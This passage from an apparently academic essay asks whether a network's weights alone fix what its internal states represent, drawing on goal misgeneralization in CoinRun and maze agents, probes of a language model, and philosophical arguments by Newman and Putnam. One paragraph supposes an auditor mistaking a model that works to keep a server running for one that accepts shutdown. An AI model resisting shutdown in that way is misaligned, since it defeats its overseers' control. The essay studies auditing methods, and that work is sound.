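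*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) showed that even "yellow" was probably the wrong description of what the agents had learned to seek. The agents receive a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red grid, 255 in the green and 0 in the blue, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using either the red grid or the green grid alone. An agent that uses only the green grid can't distinguish a green line from a yellow one, and can't detect a red line at all. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, 100 agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, although this explained only about half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred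 a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

### How states got the labels "coin" and "cheese"

Most of this evidence so far is behavioural. Researchers also looked inside such agents and used inputs to name what they found.

*Understanding RL Vision* used dataset examples to interpret an agent trained on an earlier version of CoinRun. The researchers ran a few thousand frames of the game through the network and reduced one layer's activations to a small number of directions. They then looked at the patches of screen that activated each direction most strongly and labeled it by hand. The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

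The researchers tested some labels by editing the weights. After an edit meant to blind the agent to buzzsaws, it failed 12.76% of 10,000 levels by hitting one, up from 0.37%, while its failures from other causes hardly changed. The edit was selective but incomplete, since the unedited agent hit buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when they were made invisible. After a similar edit for enemies moving left, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%.

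Both edits concerned hazards, which appeared in many different places during training. The coin was always at the end, so the label "coin" had much weaker support. The agent's estimate of its chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because of a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall. The researchers described this as mistaking the shape for a coin, but if the direction stood for something yellowish beside a wall, the agent made no mistake. The same agent also runs past the coin in a slightly different version of the game where the coin has been moved.

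Labels fitted more features when training was more varied. In agents trained on only 100 levels, two judges rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable, depending on the judge and the training run. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The judging was subjective, and the researchers regard the connection as unproven, but it makes sense that a state would respond consistently to one kind of object only if the object had appeared in many settings during training.

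In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through a maze to cheese placed somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They compared these grids with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels whose active spot moved with it.

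"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" tested the label "cheese-tracking" by copying the activations of the 11 channels from one maze into a run on another, and checking whether the mouse's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the mouse's choices mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

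Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" from a maze and a copy whose path reached further up, and adding it drew the mouse towards the top-right corner. They named each vector after the difference between its two inputs. A different pair of inputs with the same difference in activations would have suggested another name. Comparing a maze with cheese to one without also does not distinguish cheese from a yellow patch.

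Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued different goals in different circumstances. At about 5,000 forks where the mouse could go either to the cheese or to the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to a much larger system, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it text maps of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, with one token for each cell, and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

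For the main probe, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began to reason about its move, and combined each recording with the coordinates of one cell. The probe classified that cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the map. To train it, they needed the correct label for every cell, which they had because they had generated the maps. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units labelled around 70% of cells correctly. On the 11 × 11 maps, it labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It found the goal cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the map, but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the right cell.

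The decoded maps helped to distinguish mistakes from failure to pursue the goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. But the result suggests that many bad moves came from an inaccurate internal map rather than some other aim, which records of the moves alone could not have shown.

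There was less evidence that the model used the states the probes had read. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and copied them into the original run. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, at either the map's tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the map's tokens comes close to giving the model a different map. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. By Millière and Buckner's conditions, there is good evidence that the states carry information about the goal square, some evidence of error, and little evidence that these states guide the model.

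The word "goal" came from the researchers' labels. In the maps they used to train the probe, the cell marked as the goal in the text was always the cell the model was supposed to reach. The probe would have worked equally well whether the internal state represented "the cell with the goal symbol" or "the cell the model was trying to reach". To distinguish the two, someone could tell the model to go to a different symbol and see which cell the probe picked out.

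Another probe used the moves that the model went on to make as labels. It predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Using these labels requires knowing which output means "up", but not what is in each cell. They show where the model is about to go, but not its reason for going there.

### Inputs that separate the candidates

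On ordinary inputs, the probability calculation behind Dretske's account gives the same result for the coin and the wall. Suppose a unit fires in 300 frames from CoinRun's training levels, and a coin and an end wall are both in view in every one. Given that the unit fires, the probabilities of a coin and of a wall are both 1. They would still be 1 with 300,000 such frames from the same levels. A probe trained to detect coins and one trained to detect walls would get the same labels and learn the same thing.

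Intervening on the unit also fails to show whether it stands for the coin or the wall. If switching it off makes the agent stop running right, the unit plays a part in that behavior, but we would expect this in either case. An input that contains one object without the other does help. The fourth premise is therefore false of response evidence in general, and is plausible only for evidence from inputs where one candidate object appears without the other.

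No one can list every candidate for a network's goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin and opening the wall ruled out two candidates, but didn't distinguish getting further right from pressing the button that normally moves the character right. An investigator has to decide which differences matter and build inputs that test them, as with Rajcic and Søgaard's question about which cheese the mouse wants.

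Even an input that separates the possible objects leaves the frog's problem, because one can always describe an unexpected response as a mistake. Perhaps the CoinRun agent did aim for the coin and failed to recognise it away from the wall. This is hard to refute, but it would not help anyone predict what the agent does. The description that fits the agent's behaviour when coin and wall are apart is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a system will keep doing what its designers intended. Trained agents are therefore easier cases than the frog, because there is a practical reason to prefer some answers even if there is no agreed theory of content.

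### Whether training history could replace tests

A defender of Millikan's or Shea's approach might reply that tests are unnecessary. If a state's content depends on its history, an investigator should be able to work out the content from the history. AI developers can keep far better records of that history than biologists have for frogs, including every training example, every reward and the random numbers the program used. If this reply worked, an investigator would still need more than the weights, but would not need evidence of how internal states respond.

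Training records often fit two goals equally well, just as the inputs do. *CoinRun* points out that in its training levels, rewarding the agent for getting the coin is equivalent to rewarding it for going to the right. Suppose one company gives its agent 10 points for touching the coin, and another gives its agent 10 points for reaching the place where the coin stands. If they use the same levels and the same random numbers, every reward is the same, so the training programs do the same arithmetic and produce identical weights. If what an agent is about depends on what its reward was for, one agent is about coins and the other is about the end of the level. This supports the argument's third premise without an example involving a distant planet. But the two agents would do the same thing with a coin in the middle of a level, and neither company could learn what that was from its own reward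 rule.

Agents with much the same history can also turn out differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determined the starting weights and the levels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others the gem. In another experiment, with 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The seed is part of the history, so a complete record would distinguish these agents, but someone with that record would still have to repeat the training and test the result to find out which colour an agent relies on.

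A more varied training history gives better grounds for a prediction. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level then went for coins wherever they were. The maze required more variety. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. It would have been hard to predict from the two training records alone how much variety each game required.

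A large language model's training history is too big for anyone to settle such questions by reading it. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze without a door, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its training text presumably contains many such keys, as well as a lot of text about following instructions. Nobody could have worked out from that text that the model would pick up the useless key about one time in six, though the text could have given the researchers a reason to test keys.

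## Whether relational structure alone can fix what is represented

Information, use and selection all connect a network's states to objects through something outside the network. Someone who thinks internal structure is enough can reply that the examples so far have been too simple. A thermostat compares two numbers, and an addition network has the symmetry of a clock, so both are easy to relabel. A large language model contains relations among tens of thousands of words, and perhaps only one part of the world would fit them all.

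A map without place names shows only how places are related in space. A drawing of an equilateral triangle fits any three towns that are equally far apart, and there are six ways to match the towns to its corners. A triangle with sides in the ratio 3 to 4 to 5 fits fewer groups of towns, and each group in only one way. The number of distances to match grows quickly with the number of towns, from 45 for ten towns to 499,500 for a thousand. A detailed outline of the Norwegian coast matches only one coast on Earth, and a reader with a good atlas could name it without help from the person who drew it.

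If a network's states are related to one another like the points on such a map, an analyst could learn what they represent by looking for the part of the world that matches, without response evidence. The argument's third premise, that the same weights can serve in two systems whose states are about different objects, would then be true of simple devices but not of complicated ones.

### Resemblance and use

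Robert Cummins, and later Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, held that representation depends on this kind of resemblance. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes it as pairing internal states with outside things in a way that preserves a pattern of relations, even if the relations themselves differ. In a rat's brain, for example, "place cells" fire at particular locations, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. The pattern of which cells fire together therefore matches the pattern of which places are close, and in several models of route planning the brain uses it to find a short way to a goal.

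Language models contain such patterns too. Williams cites a 2021 experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who gave colour words to several models trained only on text. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the match with a standard chart of perceived colour similarity was modest but statistically significant. In other models, Gurnee and Tegmark found a direction in activation space along which historical events were ordered by date.

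Few supporters of the resemblance view think a match is enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent asteroids. Williams therefore adds that the system must exploit the match. First, later processing must be sensitive to the system's internal relations. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might match something outside the brain, but they would fail this condition because nothing in the brain reacts to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the match is, and the frog's success does not depend on how well its brain activity matches the asteroids.

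An analyst might establish the sensitivity from the weights, and interventions already provide some evidence of it. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that, when added inside a language model, turns a country's name into its capital, so that "Poland" becomes "Warsaw" and "China" becomes "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

Success depends on facts outside the network. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has, since training to predict text and training to please human raters reward different answers. Colour words raise the same problem. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look,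 so a network that matched only the patterns of word use would match the colours as a side effect. With the condition about success, the resemblance view no longer implies that internal structure alone fixes content.

### Meaning inside a causal structure

A more radical view is that a system's causal structure has meaning for the system itself, whether or not that structure resembles anything. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) explores this view with animats, simulated creatures in a world where blocks fall one at a time. An animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It has up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each of which is on or off. Albantakis and colleagues evolved animats in 50 runs of 60,000 generations each, and 13 runs produced animats that never made a mistake.

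An observer could say that these animats have the goal of catching small blocks. Albantakis calls the information behind this description extrinsic, because the observer chose the categories "small" and "large" before looking for internal states that correlate with them. Intrinsic information is what the state of one part implies about the past and future of the rest. If an AND gate is on, both its inputs must have been on, which leaves one of four possible past states. If it is off, three remain. Anyone with the wiring diagram can calculate these constraints by going through every possible state, without knowing what the sensors detect.

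On this view, a system must also be integrated to have meanings of its own. Its parts must constrain one another, so that cutting it in two anywhere would lose information. Albantakis compares two animats that do the task perfectly. In the first, signals pass only forward from sensors to motors, and the integration score is zero. In the second, two hidden elements also feed back to each other and form a small unit with a score above zero. Only the second animat therefore contains something for which a state could be meaningful.

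Weights could therefore reveal some kind of meaning, but not the kind an auditor is looking for. The two hidden elements could at best express something like "same" or "different", and nothing about them identifies blocks. Albantakis makes a similar point about a neuron in the human brain that fires whenever the person sees a picture of Jennifer Aniston. The neuron receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and none of them contains her name. The integration score doesn't predict behavior either, because the animat with a score of zero catches exactly the blocks it should. Albantakis leaves open what kind of causal structure a system would need to experience goals.

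### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in the 1920s that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928 with a theorem, which *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes. By this theorem, one can find in any collection a system of relations with "any assigned structure compatible with the cardinal number" of the collection (the number of its members).

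The objection takes only a few steps with three objects:

1. A theory states that there are three things, and that a certain relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but in no other case.
2. In logic, a relation is any set of ordered pairs.
3. Take a cup, a coin and a mountain. The pairs (cup, coin) and (coin, mountain) form a relation.
4. This relation has the structure in the theory, so the theory is true of the cup, the coin and the mountain.
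5. The same is true of any other three objects. The theory has told us only that there are at least three things.

*Structural Representation Again* (2013) uses this argument against the claim that one thing represents another by sharing its structure. A network of three units, in which the first excites the second and the second excites the third, has the same structure as the cup, the coin and the mountain. Making the network bigger does not help, because any large enough collection of things has relations that match the network's, however intricate those are.

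The obvious answer is that such lists of pairs are not real relations. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* takes this approach, using Rudolf Carnap's idea that only physical relations we can experience should count. It concludes that this avoids Newman's objection but "pure structuralism has to be given up". Other philosophers have tried to keep an abstract notion of structure by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory's language. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that this works only if we also restrict which relations count.

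The map of Norway already includes such a restriction, because its reader assumes that gaps on the paper stand for distances on the ground. If the gaps could stand for anything, such as differences in price between goods in a shop, the drawing would match far more than one coast. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether closeness in activation space stands for similarity between colours or similarity in how colour words are used. Williams said that a match leaves this question open.

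We may know how objects are related without knowing what they are. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only the number of objects. On the other, we know the structure of their relations, "but not their identity". In physics, for example, Fresnel derived equations for light as a wave in a solid ether, and Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field kept much of their form. John Worrall concluded in 1989 that the continuity was in structure and not in content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007).

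### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete set of true sentences does not determine what their words refer to. Suppose a coin, a key and a wall stand in a row from left to right, and a small language has a name for each object and the phrase "is left of". The table gives two interpretations of this language.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
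|---|---|---|
| "the coin" | The coin | The key |
| "the key" | The key | The wall |
| "the wall" | The wall | The coin |
| "is left of" | Holds for (coin, key), (coin, wall), (key, wall) | Holds for (key, wall), (key, coin), (wall, coin) |

"The coin is left of the key" is true on the usual interpretation. On the permuted one, it is about the key and the wall, and it is still true because that pair is in the list. "The wall is left of the coin" is false on both. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, and adding more sentences would not rule out the permuted interpretation, because one can permute the new words in the same way.

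According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), Putnam was attacking the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone thinks of it. He argued that its supporters must accept either that an ideal theory could pass every test and still be false, or that words such as "cat" have massively indeterminate reference. He considered both absurd, and did not himself believe that "coin" might refer to keys. Azzouni points out that Putnam distinguished theoretical constraints on reference, such as a fixed set of true sentences, from operational ones, and that theoretical constraints alone do little to fix reference.

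The usual reply is that "coin" refers to coins because coins cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other word. His critics responded that the causal relation itself connects the word with coins, however "cause" is interpreted. Someone who relies on response evidence can make this argument, but someone who relies on weights alone cannot, because the coins are not in the weights.

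David Lewis proposed another solution in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that words refer to natural groups where possible. The usual meaning of "is left of" is a simple spatial relation, whereas the permuted meaning is an arbitrary list of pairs. Someone who holds that internal structure fixes what is represented can adopt this rule, because it is the same for every system and does not require investigating a particular network's inputs.

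### Mapping any algorithm to any network

In Newman's argument, any set of pairs counts as a relation. Interpretability researchers also require a network to react correctly when they interfere with it. Suppose a network must output "yes" if two pairs of symbols are both matched or both mismatched, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and compares the two answers. For "AA, BC", the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the output is "no". If someone changes the first answer to "mismatched", both pairs count as mismatched and the output becomes "yes".

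To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers find the state that supposedly holds the first answer. They copy this state from a run where the left pair is mismatched into the run on "AA, BC" and check whether the network now outputs "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The state need not be a single neuron. Researchers use an alignment map, which is a reversible function that describes a layer's activations in terms of new variables. They replace one variable and then translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network under five assumptions:

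- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In each layer, some pattern of activation would produce each possible output.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because no two inputs lead to the same activations. A complicated enough map can therefore act as a lookup table that uses the activations to determine what the algorithm would do, then returns a pattern that makes the network do the same. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

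In experiments, the researchers found good alignments even for networks that could not do the task. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task first works out the order in which the names appear. With complicated maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models whose weights were still random. For the task with pairs of symbols, small networks with random weights reached over 80%. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to fit the map. One algorithm for the pairs stayed at about 50% with every kind of map they tried, probably because even the complicated maps were not powerful enough.

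The maps in this theorem do not change the input and output layers. So unless the maps are restricted, even an analyst who knew what every input and output stood for could not determine from the network's causal structure what the intermediate states represent. In CoinRun, for example, one algorithm could locate the coin and run to it, and another could locate the end wall and run to that. If both produce the same moves on every training level and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the agent implements both.

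*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and John Searle's arguments that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The paper accepts the result. It holds that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each alignment gives someone a way to control the network, but that few of the algorithms explain how the network will behave on new inputs.

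### Allowing only simple maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but not bend it. Sutter and colleagues' experiments on a model with 410 million parameters give some support for this restriction. Alignment with linear maps improved during training at about the same time as the model learned the task, whereas alignment with the most complicated maps was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason to prefer the linear result.

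Allowing only linear maps assumes something about how networks store information, and the assumption may be wrong. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found small networks that remember a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its length for the symbol's position. No linear map would separate the two. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss what such a network represents, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever representation they look for.

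*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps don't exclude every false finding either. Suppose that one activation records the gender of a sentence's subject, but no later layer uses it. A second activation controls the verb, which is singular when the value is below 0 and plural when it is above. An analyst re-expresses the two activations as their average and half their difference, then copies the average from a sentence about a woman into one about a man.

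| Run | Gender | Verb | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The man", with the average from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The verb's value is now 1, so the network continues with "are" instead of "is". The network doesn't use gender to choose between singular and plural, although it appears to. The new description is only a rotated and rescaled version of the old one.

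Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this false feature in a real language model, along with another that researchers could easily have believed in. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an established benchmark had suggested that language models might have a state for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found a state that seemed to track the carry, since changing it turned the answer 91 into 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained it, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model was not using the state, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. Rotations alone had not produced a good alignment for carrying, so stricter limits help, but *Parasite Features* proves that they can also fail under narrower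 conditions.

A simplicity criterion also has to apply to the outside world. A preference for natural objects rules out asteroids for the frog and permuted relations for the coin, but it does not decide between coins and walls, which are about equally natural. A general rule favouring simple maps would not by itself require evidence of how the network under study responds. But justifying the rule requires showing that it gives correct results for networks whose representations are already known by other means.

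### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

The best evidence for the reply from structure comes from methods that match one network's relations with another's. The early successes were in translation. A table of word vectors gives each word a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues took separately trained tables for two languages and looked for a rotation that would make one set of vectors indistinguishable from the other. They gave the program no translated words. From English to Spanish, its first suggestion was right for 81.7% of test words, about the same as a method given 5,000 translated pairs.

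How well the method worked depended on the languages. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić reported in 2018 that it failed almost completely between English and Finnish or Estonian. The same year, Artetxe and colleagues used a better search and got about a third of Finnish test words right, so some of the earlier failure came from the method rather than from the relations among the words.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, their internal relations converge because they all model the same world. To test this, they gave photographs to vision models and their captions to language models, then counted how often the same items were near neighbours in both. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement.

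In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues put the idea to practical use. Many programs store a document as an embedding, a single vector that a network computes from the text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate an unknown network's embeddings into those of a familiar one, without needing any document that both networks have embedded. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the familiar network's own embeddings of the same documents, where 1 means the same direction. For some pairs of networks, vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error.

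These embeddings are activations, so vec2vec works on a network's responses. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) comes closer to testing weights alone. Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons and tried to work out which neuron stood for which digit. He measured how similar the incoming weights were for each pair of output neurons, then compared this table of similarities with an average table from five other networks, trying all 3,628,800 possible orders of the neurons.

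For networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, the best match identified every digit correctly. For networks trained without it, accuracy was 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, although both kinds recognised digits about equally well. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is the same in both directions and so can't distinguish them. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added neurons. Trained networks therefore show the same advantage that a triangle with unequal sides has over an equilateral one. He also estimated how far each input neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, using a decoder trained on other networks' weights, and explained up to 84% of the variation.

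### Where the names come from

All these methods begin with something already labelled. The translation program's table contains the same English words that English speakers use. The user of vec2vec can run the familiar network on any text and see which vector it produces. Lässig knew which digit each output neuron represented in his five comparison networks.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method that estimates whether two networks carry out a task in the same way, without describing what that way is. On the task of deciding who receives the mango, average agreement was high within each of two families of language models (0.73 and 0.92) and low between them (0.13). This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. A high score is a reason to apply an existing interpretation of a small model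 to a larger one, but if nobody has interpreted either model, it shows only that they carry out the task alike.

Lässig replies that a decoder is not imposing names if it finds the same structure in many separate networks. He suggests that a universal decoder, trained on networks of many kinds, might need no information about a new network's task. His results give this some support. A classifier distinguished networks that had learned digits from those that had learned items of clothing with 99.8% accuracy, using the output weights of networks trained with dropout.

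Lässig identified a network's output neurons without running that network on any images, which is a real difficulty for the argument's conclusion as it stands. Evidence about similar networks can therefore be enough, without evidence of what the network's own states respond to. But the names in that evidence came from people who had labelled images of digits, and the method assumes that the new network developed in the same kind of environment. It would give the wrong answer for Egan's twins, whose weights are identical, because a decoder trained on mechanisms from Earth would label Twin Visua's states "edge" when they track shadows.

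Comparing the CoinRun agent with one trained on varied levels might show that the first agent lacks separate states for the coin and the end wall, but it would not show which of the two its single state represents.

### A direction for truth, up to a swap

Contrast-consistent search is an attempt to identify what a language model represents as true using only the logical relations among its states. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each question in two versions, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. Without using any correct answers, they trained a probe to turn each activation into a number between 0 and 1.

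If *p*₁ is the number for the "yes" version and *p*₂ the number for the "no" version, the training reduces the sum of two penalties:

- (*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))², which is zero if the numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should.
- The square of the smaller number, which discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own. This suggests that activations contain a recognisable structure that corresponds to truth, or something close to it.

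The structure does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" gets the same penalties, 0 and 0.01, as one that gives 0.1 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no". To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the better one, which required correct answers. They also suggested a way to choose without correct answers, based on the fact that "A and B" cannot be true unless A is. The reading that makes such statements true too often must be wrong. But this test requires knowing which word means "and", because "and" behaves like "or" if true and false are swapped, just as a gate that computes AND under one reading computes OR under the other.

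*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more serious problem. It proves that a probe based on any feature that divides questions into two groups can reduce both penalties to zero. Suppose some questions end with the word "banana" and the rest with "shed". A probe can give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every "banana" question, and do the reverse for every "shed" question. The two numbers always add to 1 and the smaller is always 0, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

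This happened in practice when the researchers added one of the two words at random to film reviews. The search tended to find which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive or negative. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the search could pick up her opinion. In that case, an auditor who wanted to know what a model believed might learn what the model thought someone else believed.

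Two penalties specify very few relations, as do Lässig's networks with two output neurons, so these failures do not show that a richer set of constraints would also fail. A belief is related to evidence, other beliefs and action, and few features of a text would fit all of those relations. Alice's opinions are among the harder features to exclude, because a person's opinions are supposed to have the same logical relations as the truth.

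Swapping two opposites would be a serious mistake when identifying a model's goal. Suppose an auditor finds that a model's planning depends on a direction in its activations that separates outcomes where a server keeps running from outcomes where it shuts down. If the auditor mixes up the two ends, a model that works to keep the server running will look like one that accepts being switched off. More structure could show which end is which if running and stopping are related differently to other things the model represents, such as electricity use or complaints from users. The auditor would then have to identify the states for electricity and complaints, or find a similar network in which someone had already identified them.

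## Methods that describe weights without running the network

Several methods seem to give an auditor the missing names. They take a network's parameters and return a list of words, a picture or a statement such as "this network plays Breakout", and some never run the network. If a method did this with no information about what the inputs and outputs stand for, it would be a counterexample to the argument's conclusion.

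### Turning weights into words

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, interpreted the weights of language models, mostly GPT-2, by comparing them with the model's own embedding table. Their procedure, vocabulary projection, has four steps.

1. Take a row of weights from inside the network that has the same length as an embedding row.
2. Multiply it entry by entry with each token's embedding row and add up the products, which gives every token a score.
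3. Sort the tokens by score and look up the highest ones in the token list.
4. Read these words and decide what they have in common.

Suppose that three tokens have the embedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the weights to be interpreted are (3, −1). The scores are 3, −1 and 2. If the token list is "coin", "wall", "gold", the top words are "coin" and "gold", and the weights seem to concern money. If the list is "rain", "desk", "storm", the same weights seem to concern the weather. Computing and ranking the scores requires only the weights. The subject matter comes from the token list, which is needed to look up the top words, and recognizing it requires someone who knows the language.

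For an attention head, the projection scores each pair of tokens by how strongly attending to one promotes the other. Dar and colleagues selected a few of the 384 heads in one version of GPT-2 and read the 50 strongest pairs for each. Some heads connected words by gender, others by geography or spelling. A ranking of 50,000 tokens is too long to read in full, so Dar and colleagues chose a mathematically rougher projection whose top few words represented the weights better.

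Olah noted that in some special cases, including transformers made only of attention heads, every operation can be described in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. The states in between then don't need to be interpreted, since "we generally understand the inputs and outputs". We understand a language model's inputs and outputs because we have its token list and can read. GPT-2 is not one of Olah's special cases, because it also has layers of neurons. Projection can show which words go with one neuron's weights, but not what a long chain of neurons does with those words.

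Projection also works on changes in weights. Dar and colleagues trained GPT-2 further (fine-tuned it) to sort film reviews into positive and negative, then subtracted the old weights from the new ones. Projecting the differences often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", so an analyst could have guessed the new task without seeing a review. But sometimes the negative of the difference gave these words instead. Reversing the signs of the weights in the example above to (−3, 1) makes "wall" the top word instead of "coin". An analyst who accepts a meaningful list from either the difference or its negative learns what the change concerns, but could still confuse a network that favours something with one that avoids it.

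Later versions of the method use more than a token list. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looks for traits that a student model picks up from a teacher model by training on number sequences that never mention the trait. For each candidate word, the researchers ran the original model on phrases ending in that word to find a direction for it, then measured how far the student's weights had moved along that direction. The right word ranked first for 14 of the 15 students whose trait was a colour, even though the colours did not show up in generated images. The researchers did not have to run the student, but they did have to run the original model and choose the candidate words. Because the method squares its measurements, it would give the same score to a change that promotes a colour and to the opposite change.

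*From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports a failed attempt to learn what three adapters for a text game called ALFWorld did by projecting them. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. For every adapter, most of the game's command words came first in some layer, direction or sign. With so many places to look, a relevant word at the top of a list was no evidence of what a particular adapter did.

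### Pictures of what excites a unit

Feature visualisation is a similar method for image networks. A program starts with an image of random noise. It then repeatedly runs the network, calculates how to change each pixel to make a chosen unit more active, and updates the image. A person looks at the final image and says that the unit detects, for example, wheels.

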